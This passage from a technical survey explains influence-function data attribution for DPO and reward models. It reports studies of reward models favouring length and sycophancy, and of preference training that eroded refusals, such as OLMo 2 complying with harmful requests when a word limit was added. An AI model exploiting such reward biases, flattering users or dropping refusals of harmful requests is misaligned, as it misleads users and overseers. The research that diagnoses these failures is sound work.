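Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step never narrows the gap. The separate changes can each be positive or negative. For example, if $\|g^+\|^2=4$, $\|g^-\|^2=9$ and $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle=5$, the chosen response's log-probability changes by $-C$ and the rejected one's by $-4C$, so the gap widens by $3C$. This pair gets a positive score when the target is the margin, but a negative score when the target is the chosen response's log-probability.

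Both probabilities fall when the inner product lies between a smaller $\|g^+\|^2$ and a larger $\|g^-\|^2$, and both rise when the sizes are reversed. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often larger. In their DPO runs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, both log-probabilities tended to fall. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to a related cause: the logarithm is steep near zero, so lowering the probability of an already unlikely rejected response changes the loss a lot and can dominate the update. Many papers have reported the joint decline, but *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the theory as still partial.

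The chosen answer is more likely to lose probability when it shares wording with the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short statements. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When the same words followed "Positive" and "Negative" in both answers, the chosen answer became less likely, and the drop was larger for the longer continuation. The gradients of the two differing words pointed in opposing directions, while those of the matching words were closely aligned, which raised the inner product between the two answers' gradients.

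Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability, and they tracked which responses became more likely instead. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a more serious case, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The share of training prompts that the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The margin between two refusals can rise steadily throughout such a run, so monitoring it can miss the drop in refusals.

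To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues compute a similarity score called CHES from the hidden states at each token of the two responses:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^+,\sum_k h_k^-\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_k^+\Big\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' expression for the chosen response, but with the sign reversed and summed hidden states in place of gradients. It estimates how far a pair pushes down its own chosen response and needs only a forward pass. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the CHES ranking of UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The higher a set ranked, the more the log-probability of the chosen responses fell. Edit distance between the chosen and rejected responses did not predict this fall. Like other sums over tokens, the score is affected by length, and pairs with longer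 rejected responses tend to score higher. The researchers therefore used a length-normalized version for the refusal data, where training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals.

With DPO, it is safer to score the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately. The influence formula is linear in the target, so the margin score is $\beta$ times the difference between these two scores and needs no separate influence calculation. The two scores can still fail to capture the behaviour that matters, since in the refusal experiment the probability went to responses outside the pair. If the concern is that a model complies with unsafe requests, the target should include the log-probability of complying responses, averaged over several wordings so that the result does not depend on one exact text.

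## Tracing a reward model's length preference to specific pairs

Reward models tend to score longer responses higher, even when the extra text adds nothing. The influence formula can identify the preference pairs that caused this bias if its target is a measure that gets worse as the bias grows. Min and colleagues use the loss on validation pairs in which the chosen response is the shorter one. A model that favors length gets these pairs wrong, so a training pair that strengthened the bias raised this loss and has a positive influence score.

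The procedure has four steps:

1. Build a validation set that isolates the bias.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on that set, at the parameters of the trained reward model.
3. Compute the gradient of every training pair and combine it with the validation gradient in the influence formula.
4. Read the pairs with the highest scores, relabel or remove the ones that look wrong, and retrain.

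### A worked example with two features

Suppose a reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of two features, quality and length, with weights $(1, 0.5)$. Ideally the weight on length would be zero. In one validation pair, the two responses are equally good and the chosen one is one unit shorter, so the feature difference, chosen minus rejected, is $(0,-1)$.

The margin of this pair is $-0.5$, so the model prefers the wrong response and gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.38. The gradient of a pair's loss is minus the probability of the opposite label times the difference vector, which here is

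$$-0.62\times(0,-1)=(0,\ 0.62).$$

Raising the length weight would raise the validation loss, while changing the quality weight would not affect it. If we replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and drop the constant $1/n$, a training pair's influence score is minus the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the validation loss. For pair D in the table below, the margin is 0, the gradient is $-0.5\times(-1,2)=(0.5,-1)$, and the inner product is $-0.62$.

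| Training pair | Chosen minus rejected | Chosen response is | Margin | Inner product | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | better and longer | 1.5 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| B | (1, −1) | better and shorter | 0.5 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| C | (0, 2) | equally good, much longer | 1 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| D | (−1, 2) | worse and much longer | 0 | −0.62 | +0.62 |

D has the highest score, and its label is probably a mistake. A also has a positive score, but its label is correct because the annotator chose the better response, which was also longer. A positive score indicates that a pair teaches the reward model to prefer longer responses, whether or not its label is wrong.

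To first order, flipping A would lower the validation loss by 0.62, as much as removing D would, but it would also teach the model to prefer the worse response. Relabelling every high-scoring pair without reading it can therefore reduce the length preference while making the model worse at judging quality.

The inverse Hessian makes the overlap worse in this example. If we treat the four pairs as the whole training set and use their curvature at the same weights, the scores become 0.13 for A, −0.01 for B, 0.21 for C and 0.21 for D. The two weights interact because a higher quality weight shrinks the margin of D, and training compensates by raising the length weight. The scores therefore attribute part of the length preference to pairs that raise the quality weight. They describe the effect of retraining more accurately, but the suspicious label no longer stands out.

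### Designing the validation set

The validation pair in the example had responses of equal quality, which is rare in real data. Min and colleagues built what they call the Concise set from the validation split of Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements on conversations with an assistant. They selected pairs only by token count, keeping the 2,629 of 6,121 whose chosen response was shorter than the rejected one. The shorter responses were presumably also better on average, since annotators had preferred them.

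A validation pair like that has a difference closer to $(1,-1)$, which changes the scores. A drops to exactly zero, because training on it helps the validation pair through quality as much as it hurts through length. D still scores highest, at 0.57. However, a training pair with difference $(-1,0)$, which has a wrong label and no length difference, now scores 0.28, above C's 0.20. So natural pairs are better for finding bad labels, while pairs matched on quality are better for explaining where a length preference came from.

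In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) make matched pairs of responses to measure how much reward models depend on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each query, a language model rewrites a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The pair consists of the two rewritten texts, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

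Such a pair still needs a label, and the obvious one is sometimes wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models they tested preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. A validation set that always favored prose would therefore mark training pairs as harmful when they reflect what people want. For jargon and vagueness the disagreement was above 50%, so validation sets against those features would be better justified.

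The range of response lengths in the validation set also matters. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) fitted a flexible curve to the relation between length and reward. The reward rose almost linearly for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. The single length weight in the example cannot describe this pattern. If a validation set contains only short responses, the training pairs that shaped how the model treats long ones may receive low influence scores.

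### Storing the gradients

Scoring every pair requires its gradient, and the gradients for 100,000 pairs would fill 15.6 terabytes in Min and colleagues' setting. Min and colleagues shrink each gradient with a random projection called OPORP (one permutation, one random projection). OPORP shuffles the gradient's entries, multiplies each by a random sign $\rho_i=\pm1$, divides the result into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries, and sums the entries in each bin. It uses the same shuffle and signs for every gradient.

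The inner products that DataInf needs survive this compression. For two gradients $u$ and $v$ with compressed versions $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$,

$$\langle\tilde u,\tilde v\rangle=\sum_i u_iv_i+\sum_{\text{bins}}\ \sum_{i\neq j\ \text{in the bin}}\rho_i\rho_j\,u_iv_j.$$

The first sum is the inner product we want. The terms of the second sum have random signs and average to zero, so they add noise but no systematic error.

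For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores afterwards took 92.3 seconds. Uncompressed DataInf took 28.8 hours because it cannot store the gradients and has to compute them twice. Detection was about as accurate either way. On the test described next, the area under the curve was 0.800 with compression and 0.794 without it. The compressed gradients take up 24.4 gigabytes and can be reused, so testing for a second bias requires only the gradients of a new validation set and another short calculation.

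### A test with planted label flips

To test whether high scores can be used to find biased labels, Min and colleagues deliberately biased some of the labels in 15,000 training pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. In a fifth of the pairs, they reversed the label wherever the annotator had chosen the shorter response, which changed 6.56% of all labels. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, as a reward model with LoRA for four epochs and scored the training pairs against the Concise set.

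A second experiment planted sycophancy in another 15,000 pairs. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, rated how sycophantic each response was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the label when the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the pairs. The validation set had 171 pairs in which the chosen response was less sycophantic. The models' ratings are noisy. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.56, although two human raters agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.62.

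The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly picked flipped pair scores higher than a randomly picked unflipped one. The table also gives average precision, the share of flagged pairs that are really flipped, averaged over different flagging thresholds. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and an average precision equal to the share of flipped labels in the data.

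| Detector | Length: AUC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Low model confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance to the validation set | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
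| Mahalanobis distance to the validation set | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.5 | 0.042 |

The model confidence baseline ranks pairs by the probability the reward model gives to the opposite label, which is exactly the weight $1-\sigma(D)$ in the pair's gradient. The influence score adds the direction of the gradient and its agreement with the validation set, and this extra information accounts for the rise from 0.616 to 0.800.

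The researchers also showed each pair to GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro with three examples and asked which response was more helpful. At the same false positive rate, influence scores detected 5.3% more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the gains were 14.8% over GPT-4o and 11.9% over Gemini. The researchers did not tell the two language models directly which bias to look for, which made the task harder. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not improve its results.

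The baselines don't include a rule that flags every pair whose chosen response is longer. This rule would find every planted length flip, because the chosen response is longer in all of them. In the validation split, the chosen response is longer in 57% of pairs. If the same was true of the training pairs before the flips, the rule would have an AUC of about 0.70, better than any of the four baselines in the table. Influence scores still beat it, but by much less than they beat the four baselines.

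### Which validation sets work

Min and colleagues repeated the length test with other validation sets. Fifty pairs gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set. For sycophancy, accuracy levelled off at about 100 pairs. A person can label that many in a day or two, which makes the method practical for biases that need expert judgement.

The source of the pairs mattered more than their number. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, in which the better response was again the shorter one, the AUC fell to 0.620. HelpSteer2 has prompts from real ChatGPT users and responses from a newer model, while Anthropic-HH mostly has simple questions. The gradient for "shorter is better" in one dataset evidently overlaps only partly with the gradient for it in another.

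The researchers also used the 3,492 validation pairs whose chosen response was longer, the opposite of the Concise set. The AUC was 0.202, and exactly reversing the Concise set's ranking would have given 0.200. Annotators had preferred the chosen responses in both sets, so if quality had dominated the validation gradients, the flips would have ranked near the top with either set. The near-perfect reversal suggests that the scores mostly track length. This matches the two-feature example, where reversing the validation pair to $(0,1)$ reverses the ranking exactly. The full validation set, which contains both kinds of pair, did worse than the Concise set but better than chance.

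### How many flagged pairs are really flipped

An AUC of 0.8 sounds high, but it takes no account of how rare the flips are. Of the 15,000 pairs, 984 had a flipped label and 14,016 did not. Min and colleagues report that when the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the flips, the detector correctly passes 66.4% of the other pairs. It therefore catches 787 flips and also flags 4,709 unflipped pairs:

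$$\text{precision}=\frac{787}{787+4709}\approx 14\%.$$

This is about twice the 6.56% that random picking would give, but six out of seven flagged pairs still have their original label, and a reviewer would have to read more than a third of the dataset. Flagging every pair whose chosen response is longer would give a precision of about 10%. For sycophancy, the same calculation gives a precision of 6.4%, compared with a base rate of 4.17%, and the detector flags half the data.

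Precision is better near the top of the ranking, as the average precision of 0.237 implies. A reviewer with limited time would read only the first few hundred pairs and accept missing most of the flips. The 14% may also be too low, because every unflipped pair counts as a false alarm, even though some of the original labels in Anthropic-HH are wrong.

### Original labels and retraining

For a survey, Min and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels, took the 100 pairs with the highest scores against the Concise set, and mixed in 100 random pairs for comparison. Four annotators, two of whom had co-written the paper, picked the more helpful response in each pair without seeing the original label.

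| Pairs | Annotators disagreed with the label | Agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100 (sycophancy data) | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the best evidence that the scores are useful on real data. For length, the flagged pairs were 3.6 times as likely to be mislabelled as random ones. But the annotators agreed with the original label in 38 of the 100, so pairs like A are common even at the top of a real ranking.

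The survey is weaker evidence that length caused the errors. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have large gradients, and wrong labels are overrepresented among them whatever caused the mislabeling. A comparison with random pairs therefore can't distinguish errors caused by length from errors with other causes. That would require a second control group, such as pairs whose chosen response is longer by the same amount or pairs on which the model has equally low confidence.

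Min and colleagues also flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs in the corrupted dataset and trained new reward models. When they flipped 9.84% of the labels, 1.5 times the number they had corrupted, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on the Concise set but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs with a longer chosen response.

Relabelling changed the reward model's length preference more than it improved its accuracy. When the two held-out sets are weighted by size, the model trained on corrupted labels picked the longer response in 47% of pairs, the model trained on clean labels in 42%, and the model trained on relabelled data in 37%. Relabelling therefore reduced the length preference to below its level before the corruption. Overall accuracy was 47% for the corrupted data and 49% for both the clean and the relabelled data, which is no better than guessing. The sycophancy results are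 more encouraging. Relabelling raised overall accuracy from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for clean labels, although the two sets together hold only 321 pairs.

The scores can also help correct a labeller's general habits. In a simulation, an expert, Alice, labels 432 pairs from HelpSteer2, and a non-expert, Bob, labels 8,218. Each chooses between responses using a weighted sum of their ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gives verbosity a negative weight, while all five versions of Bob give it a positive one. The researchers scored Bob's pairs against Alice's, split them at the median, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two halves using the four ratings. They then gave Bob the classifier's weights as his new strategy. His agreement with Alice, initially about 73%, improved by 15.8%, and his reward model's accuracy improved by 2.2%. The simulation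 assumes that Bob and Alice rate every response identically and differ only in their weights, which makes the task easier than it would be with people.

### Planted bias and natural bias

Planted flips let researchers check influence scores against known answers, which natural data lack. Tests with these flips show that the signal survives DataInf, LoRA and heavy compression in a model with eight billion parameters, which was not obvious beforehand. But planted flips are a poor stand-in for natural length bias. Each flip contradicts an annotator's judgement, so most flips resemble D. They also all come from one simple rule and make up a small part of the data. Finally, such a test measures only whether the scores recover the flips, not whether the highest-scoring pairs account for most of the model's length preference.

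If many correctly labeled pairs each contribute a little to the length preference, the highest-ranked pairs may not account for most of it. In the worked example, a hundred correct pairs like A have a total score of about 11, and ten mislabeled pairs like D have a total of about 6. The correct pairs would account for most of the preference, even though each one ranks far below the mislabeled pairs.

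Older work suggests that natural length bias can be strong in a reward model even when the preference data only mildly favors longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, with three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). Annotators or their substitutes preferred the longer response in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, respectively, while the correlations between reward and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

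To see why, the researchers recorded the margin of every training pair over several epochs. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most of the data. In most of the pairs they did learn confidently, the chosen response was longer, and this pattern was more consistent at higher average margins. In nearly all the pairs that a model confidently got wrong, the annotator had chosen the shorter response.

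This pattern is a problem for influence scores computed at the end of training. The easily learned pairs, which presumably taught the model to favor length, have large margins by then, so the weight $1-\sigma(D)$ makes their scores small. The pairs that contradict the length rule have the largest gradients and get strongly negative scores. Scores from early checkpoints, or flip scores, which do not contain this weight, should show more accurately where the preference came from.

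Changing the data did not reliably remove the preference. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset so that longer and shorter chosen responses were equally common at every length difference. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. They also tried discarding about half of the pairs based on the model's confidence in them, but the correlation on WebGPT was still 0.67. Removing only the 100 pairs with the highest influence scores is therefore unlikely to make much difference. These models are small and old, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis with influence scores on a current reward model.

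### Where reward-model biases come from

Work from 2025 and 2026 points to several origins, and influence scores over preference pairs can reach only some of them.

The first is a mild skew in the labels that training amplifies. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, on which all four of their reward models were trained. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The skew is a plausible cause, but the study compares whole datasets with whole models and does not test it by removing pairs.

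Sometimes the bias comes from the labeller. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences from Gemma, a Google model that labelled the data using Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a guide. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted reward for sycophancy was positive. When a labeller applies the same bias throughout, no individual labels stand out as odd, and relabelling the top-scoring pairs with the same model would reproduce the bias.

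A bias can also depend on which models wrote the responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular model families, and notes that these families dominate the widely used open preference datasets. It also warns about reward models that favor the style of their own base model. If a preference predates reward training, no preference pair introduced it, and influence scores could show only which pairs strengthened or weakened it.

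An identification problem underlies these cases. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, so the data may not show whether people liked a response for its length or for something that tends to come with length. Pair A's label, for example, is consistent with a preference for quality, for length, or for both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires other pairs, such as B, or a validation set built for that purpose.

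When a bias is spread over much of the data, adding pairs that oppose it may work better than searching for the pairs that cause it. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected response. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

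Both approaches should be checked for effects on features other than the target. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward in a GRPO run, the responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither change appeared without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published bias corrections, and none was reported in enough detail to rule out this kind of shift. Relabelling pairs by their length scores could have the same side effect, so a retrained reward model should also be tested for sycophancy, overconfidence and accuracy.

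## Retraining tests on preference data

When Min and colleagues flipped the labels with the highest influence scores and retrained their reward model, its length preference weakened. However, they had introduced part of that bias themselves, whereas in ordinary preference data nobody knows in advance which pairs matter. To find out whether the high-scoring pairs cause a behaviour, researchers have to change those pairs, retrain from the same starting checkpoint, and measure the behaviour again.

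Changing any large part of a dataset can shift a model's behaviour, so a retraining test needs a control that makes the same change to an equal number of random pairs. It also needs repeated runs, because results vary by chance from one run to the next. Most studies have the resources for only one run per condition.

### Pruning a reward model's training data

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tried to improve a reward model by removing harmful training pairs. They used LoRA to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from TL;DR, without the original posts. For each of 100 validation pairs, they used the conjugate gradient method to multiply its gradient by the damped inverse Hessian for LoRA's 1.2 million weights. They then averaged each training pair's influence scores over the validation pairs,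 removed the worst pairs, and retrained.

The largest gain in accuracy was 1.5%, after removing 10% of the pairs, and the researchers say it is not statistically significant. They tested on 1,000 pairs, so at accuracies between 50% and 70% the standard error is about 1.5 points, as large as the gain. Removing 15% of the pairs left accuracy about where it was with the full dataset.

Removing helpful pairs had a much clearer effect. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30% of pairs ranked most helpful by gradient similarity (the identity approximation), accuracy fell to chance. Removing the top 30% ranked by influence function lowered it only to about 56%. The two rankings largely agreed on the worst pairs, but agreed on the best pairs at close to the rate expected by chance.

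The researchers suggest that curvature matters more around harmful examples than around helpful ones. Another explanation is that training was short. Three epochs at this batch size come to only about 200 steps, at a low learning rate, so the model probably stopped far from a minimum. The inverse Hessian describes how a minimum shifts, whereas gradient similarity estimates how much each pair contributes to the next small step, which may be closer to what happens in a short run. This would not explain why gradient similarity did no better than random at finding harmful pairs, but those differences are small enough to be noise.

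### Splitting DPO data into thirds

Zhang and colleagues tested their DPO influence scores on 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they scored every training pair against 3,000 validation pairs, split the training pairs into thirds by score, and continued DPO from that checkpoint on each third separately. They then tracked the loss and the average reward margin on 300 test pairs.

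| Third, by predicted effect on validation loss | Loss on test pairs | Average margin on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it most | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |
| Near zero | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Raises it most | Rises | Falls below zero |

The harmful third gave the predicted results, but the middle third unexpectedly gave better results than the third with the most helpful scores. The researchers found the same pattern with overlapping groups that each contained 60% of the data.

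Training on the most helpful third eventually raised both the loss and the average margin. This can happen because the DPO loss falls only slightly when an already large margin grows, but rises steeply when a margin becomes negative. If two test pairs both have a margin of 1, the average loss is 0.31. If their margins become 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this third teaches the model to separate a few pairs very widely but makes it worse at separating many others.

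They therefore propose the truncated influence function, which discards both ends of the ranking. It keeps a pair only if

$$\delta_{\text{low}}<I(z)<\delta_{\text{high}},$$

where the two thresholds are percentiles of the scores. The result is a yes-or-no rule for selecting data and no longer estimates how much a pair changes the target.

### Noisy validation data or steps that are too large

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results at the helpful end of the ranking to the validation set. Preference labels are subjective, so the validation gradient only roughly represents what people want, and a very high score may mean a pair fits the validation set's errors. Their derivation treats each observed score as a true score plus independent noise. As the noise grows, the correlation between observed and true scores falls, and the top of the ranking becomes less reliable.

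This argument explains why the top third might be less helpful than its scores suggest, but not why it would be worse than the middle. If the true scores and the noise are both roughly normal, a pair with a higher observed score still has a higher expected true score, so noise shrinks the top third's advantage without reversing it. The test pairs also come from UltraFeedback, so they should share its labelling habits, and a model that learned those habits should do well on the test pairs.

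A simpler explanation is that the scores are first-order estimates, which hold only for small steps. Suppose training moves the parameters a distance $s$ along the direction that the top third favors. The test loss is then approximately

$$L(s)\approx L(0)-as+\tfrac12 bs^2,$$

where $a$ is the initial slope and $b$ the curvature. The loss falls until $s=a/b$ and is back at its starting value at $s=2a/b$. The influence score in this experiment measures only $a$, because it replaces the Hessian with the identity. A group of pairs chosen for a large $a$ will move the model quickly in one direction, and training on that group alone removes the other pairs that would have held it back.

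This account predicts that the loss first falls and then rises, as observed. It also fits the steady improvement from training on the middle third. The model has already learned many of those pairs, so training on them moves the parameters slowly.

The evidence favors the small-step explanation but is not conclusive, and both effects could be present. The loss on the 3,000 validation pairs would help to distinguish them. If it also rises late in training, the steps were too large. If it keeps falling while the test loss rises, the model is overfitting to the validation set. It would also help to recompute the scores every few steps, or to compare the thirds at the point where each reaches its lowest test loss. If the top third does best in that comparison, early stopping would be a better remedy than discarding that third.

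### Selecting pairs with forward passes

Because exact scores are slow to compute, Zhang and colleagues select data with the two correlated quantities that are faster to compute. LossDiff is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under the auxiliary model trained on the validation pairs. The implicit reward margin (IRM) is their name for the pair's margin. Their rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both quantities fall in the middle of their ranges.

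For 5,000 pairs and the Llama model, the forward passes took 5 minutes, excluding the time to train the auxiliary model, while the exact scores took 10 hours. The proxies are most accurate early in training. By the fifth epoch on the Llama model, the margin's correlation with the exact score had fallen from 0.67 to 0.06.

The combined rule selected much the same data as the truncated influence function. The two selections overlapped by 0.77 to 0.78 after one epoch and by about 0.67 after five, measured as a share of the smaller selection. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because the rule kept between 52% and 64% of the data in the main experiments, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 0.52 to 0.64.

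For those experiments, Zhang and colleagues used about 49,000 training pairs, five models with up to 8 billion parameters, and both DPO and SLiC. They measured how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of its supervised fine-tuned starting point. Compared with training on all the data, selection improved this win rate by 13.58% on average. That is a relative gain and comes to about 9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, the win rates were:

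| Training data | Share of pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 78.4% |
| Random selection | 64% | 75.9% |
| Highest scores from GPT-4 | 64% | 81.1% |
| Highest scores from an external reward model | 64% | 83.8% |
| LossDiff-IRM | 64% | 87.1% |

The gain clearly comes from which pairs the rule selects, since random selection did not help. The gain is weaker evidence for influence scores themselves, because the margin needs no validation set and difficulty alone may account for part of the benefit. The rule drops both the pairs the model finds easiest and those it gets most wrong. On the smallest model, where exact scores were feasible to compute, selecting with the truncated influence function worked about as well as LossDiff-IRM.

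Zhang and colleagues also argue that the value of a preference pair depends on the model, and that a pair can help one model and harm another. The pairs selected for two models overlapped more when the models were from the same family. Filtering by GPT-4's scores, which don't depend on the model being trained, raised Llama's win rate on all four test sets but lowered Qwen3-8B's on one of them from 62% to 52%, though that set has only 80 questions. The overlaps are hard to interpret because both quantities in the rule are computed from the model's own losses, and would differ between models even if the same pairs were best for all of them. A more direct test would be to train each model on the pairs selected for another and compare the results with those from training on its own pairs.

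### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, tests attribution on a harmful behaviour that nobody planted. The model, OLMo 2, is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. Its developers collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. For each prompt, they used the highest-graded response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

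After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 responses to each, it gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time, whereas before DPO it almost never did.

Xiao and Aranguri discovered the behaviour with an attribution method based on activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads text. They take one response from the model after DPO and one from the model before it, feed both through the pre-DPO model, and average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each response. The difference between the two averages represents the change in behaviour. The same calculation on a training pair's chosen and rejected responses gives a difference that represents what the pair teaches. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two differences.

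The researchers clustered these similarities for random user prompts and random training pairs, and found a group of prompts where only the DPO model complied. In the matching training pairs, a compliant response was labelled as chosen and a refusal as rejected. To score the whole dataset, the researchers averaged the behaviour differences over 150 prompts that triggered the problem. As a check, they added twice this average to the earlier model's activations, and the harmful response rate rose from 0% to 29%.

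For comparison, they adapted LESS, the gradient-based selection method, to DPO:

1. Train a LoRA adapter with DPO on a random 5% of the pairs for four epochs, saving checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the DPO gradient of every training pair for the LoRA weights, rescale it as the Adam optimizer would, and project it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compare it with the gradients of the 150 validation pairs that favor harmful responses.
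4. Average the scores over the checkpoints.

Another baseline ranked pairs by the difference in toxicity between their two responses, as rated by a language model. The activation method took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the language-model judge cost $500.

The researchers then removed the highest-ranked pairs or switched their labels, and repeated the full DPO run each time. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

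| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, halved the behaviour when LESS or the toxicity judge chose them, while random removal had little effect. This is good evidence that a small group of pairs caused much of the behaviour. All three methods work to some extent, and the best one depends on how many pairs are removed. LESS did better than activations for small removals but much worse at 30,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient similarity becomes noisy further down the ranking.

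Some of these differences may be due to chance. The reported confidence intervals are about half a point or less, but they reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. Randomly removing pairs gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%, so confirming a gap of a point or two between methods requires repeated runs.

Switching labels gave the lowest rate in the table, 1.66%, but part of that effect did not depend on which pairs were chosen. Switching 30,000 random labels also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. The random switches reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 72.5% to 68.5%, about as much as the targeted switches did. Switched labels contradict the rest of the data, so they probably weaken everything the model learns from DPO, including the harmful behaviour. Removing pairs did not noticeably reduce mathematics scores.

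To first order, the influence formula predicts that switching a pair's label changes the target at least as much as removing the pair, and in the same direction. At 3,000 pairs, however, switching was less effective than removal for all three targeted rankings, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of corrected pairs before they outweigh the noise. The influence formula is linear, so it cannot represent such a threshold.

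They also removed every pair with a response from the four models whose chosen responses appeared disproportionately often among the top 3,000. This lowered the rate to 2.33% with the activation ranking and to 1.17% with a variant that scores each pair by its best match among the 150 behaviour differences. Mathematics scores did not fall. Each removal discarded more than 90,000 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, and the comparison does not include removing the pairs from four randomly chosen models.

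### Reweighting and rewriting

An influence score describes the effect of changing an example's weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether changing the content of high-scoring examples works better than reweighting them. They studied supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs, and their main target was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise.

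The study used EK-FAC to rank the training data of four open models, with 300 abstention queries as the target. It then deleted the top and bottom 2.5% of examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses with ones that either abstained or answered the question. For comparison, it made the same changes to random examples. Every run used the same data order.

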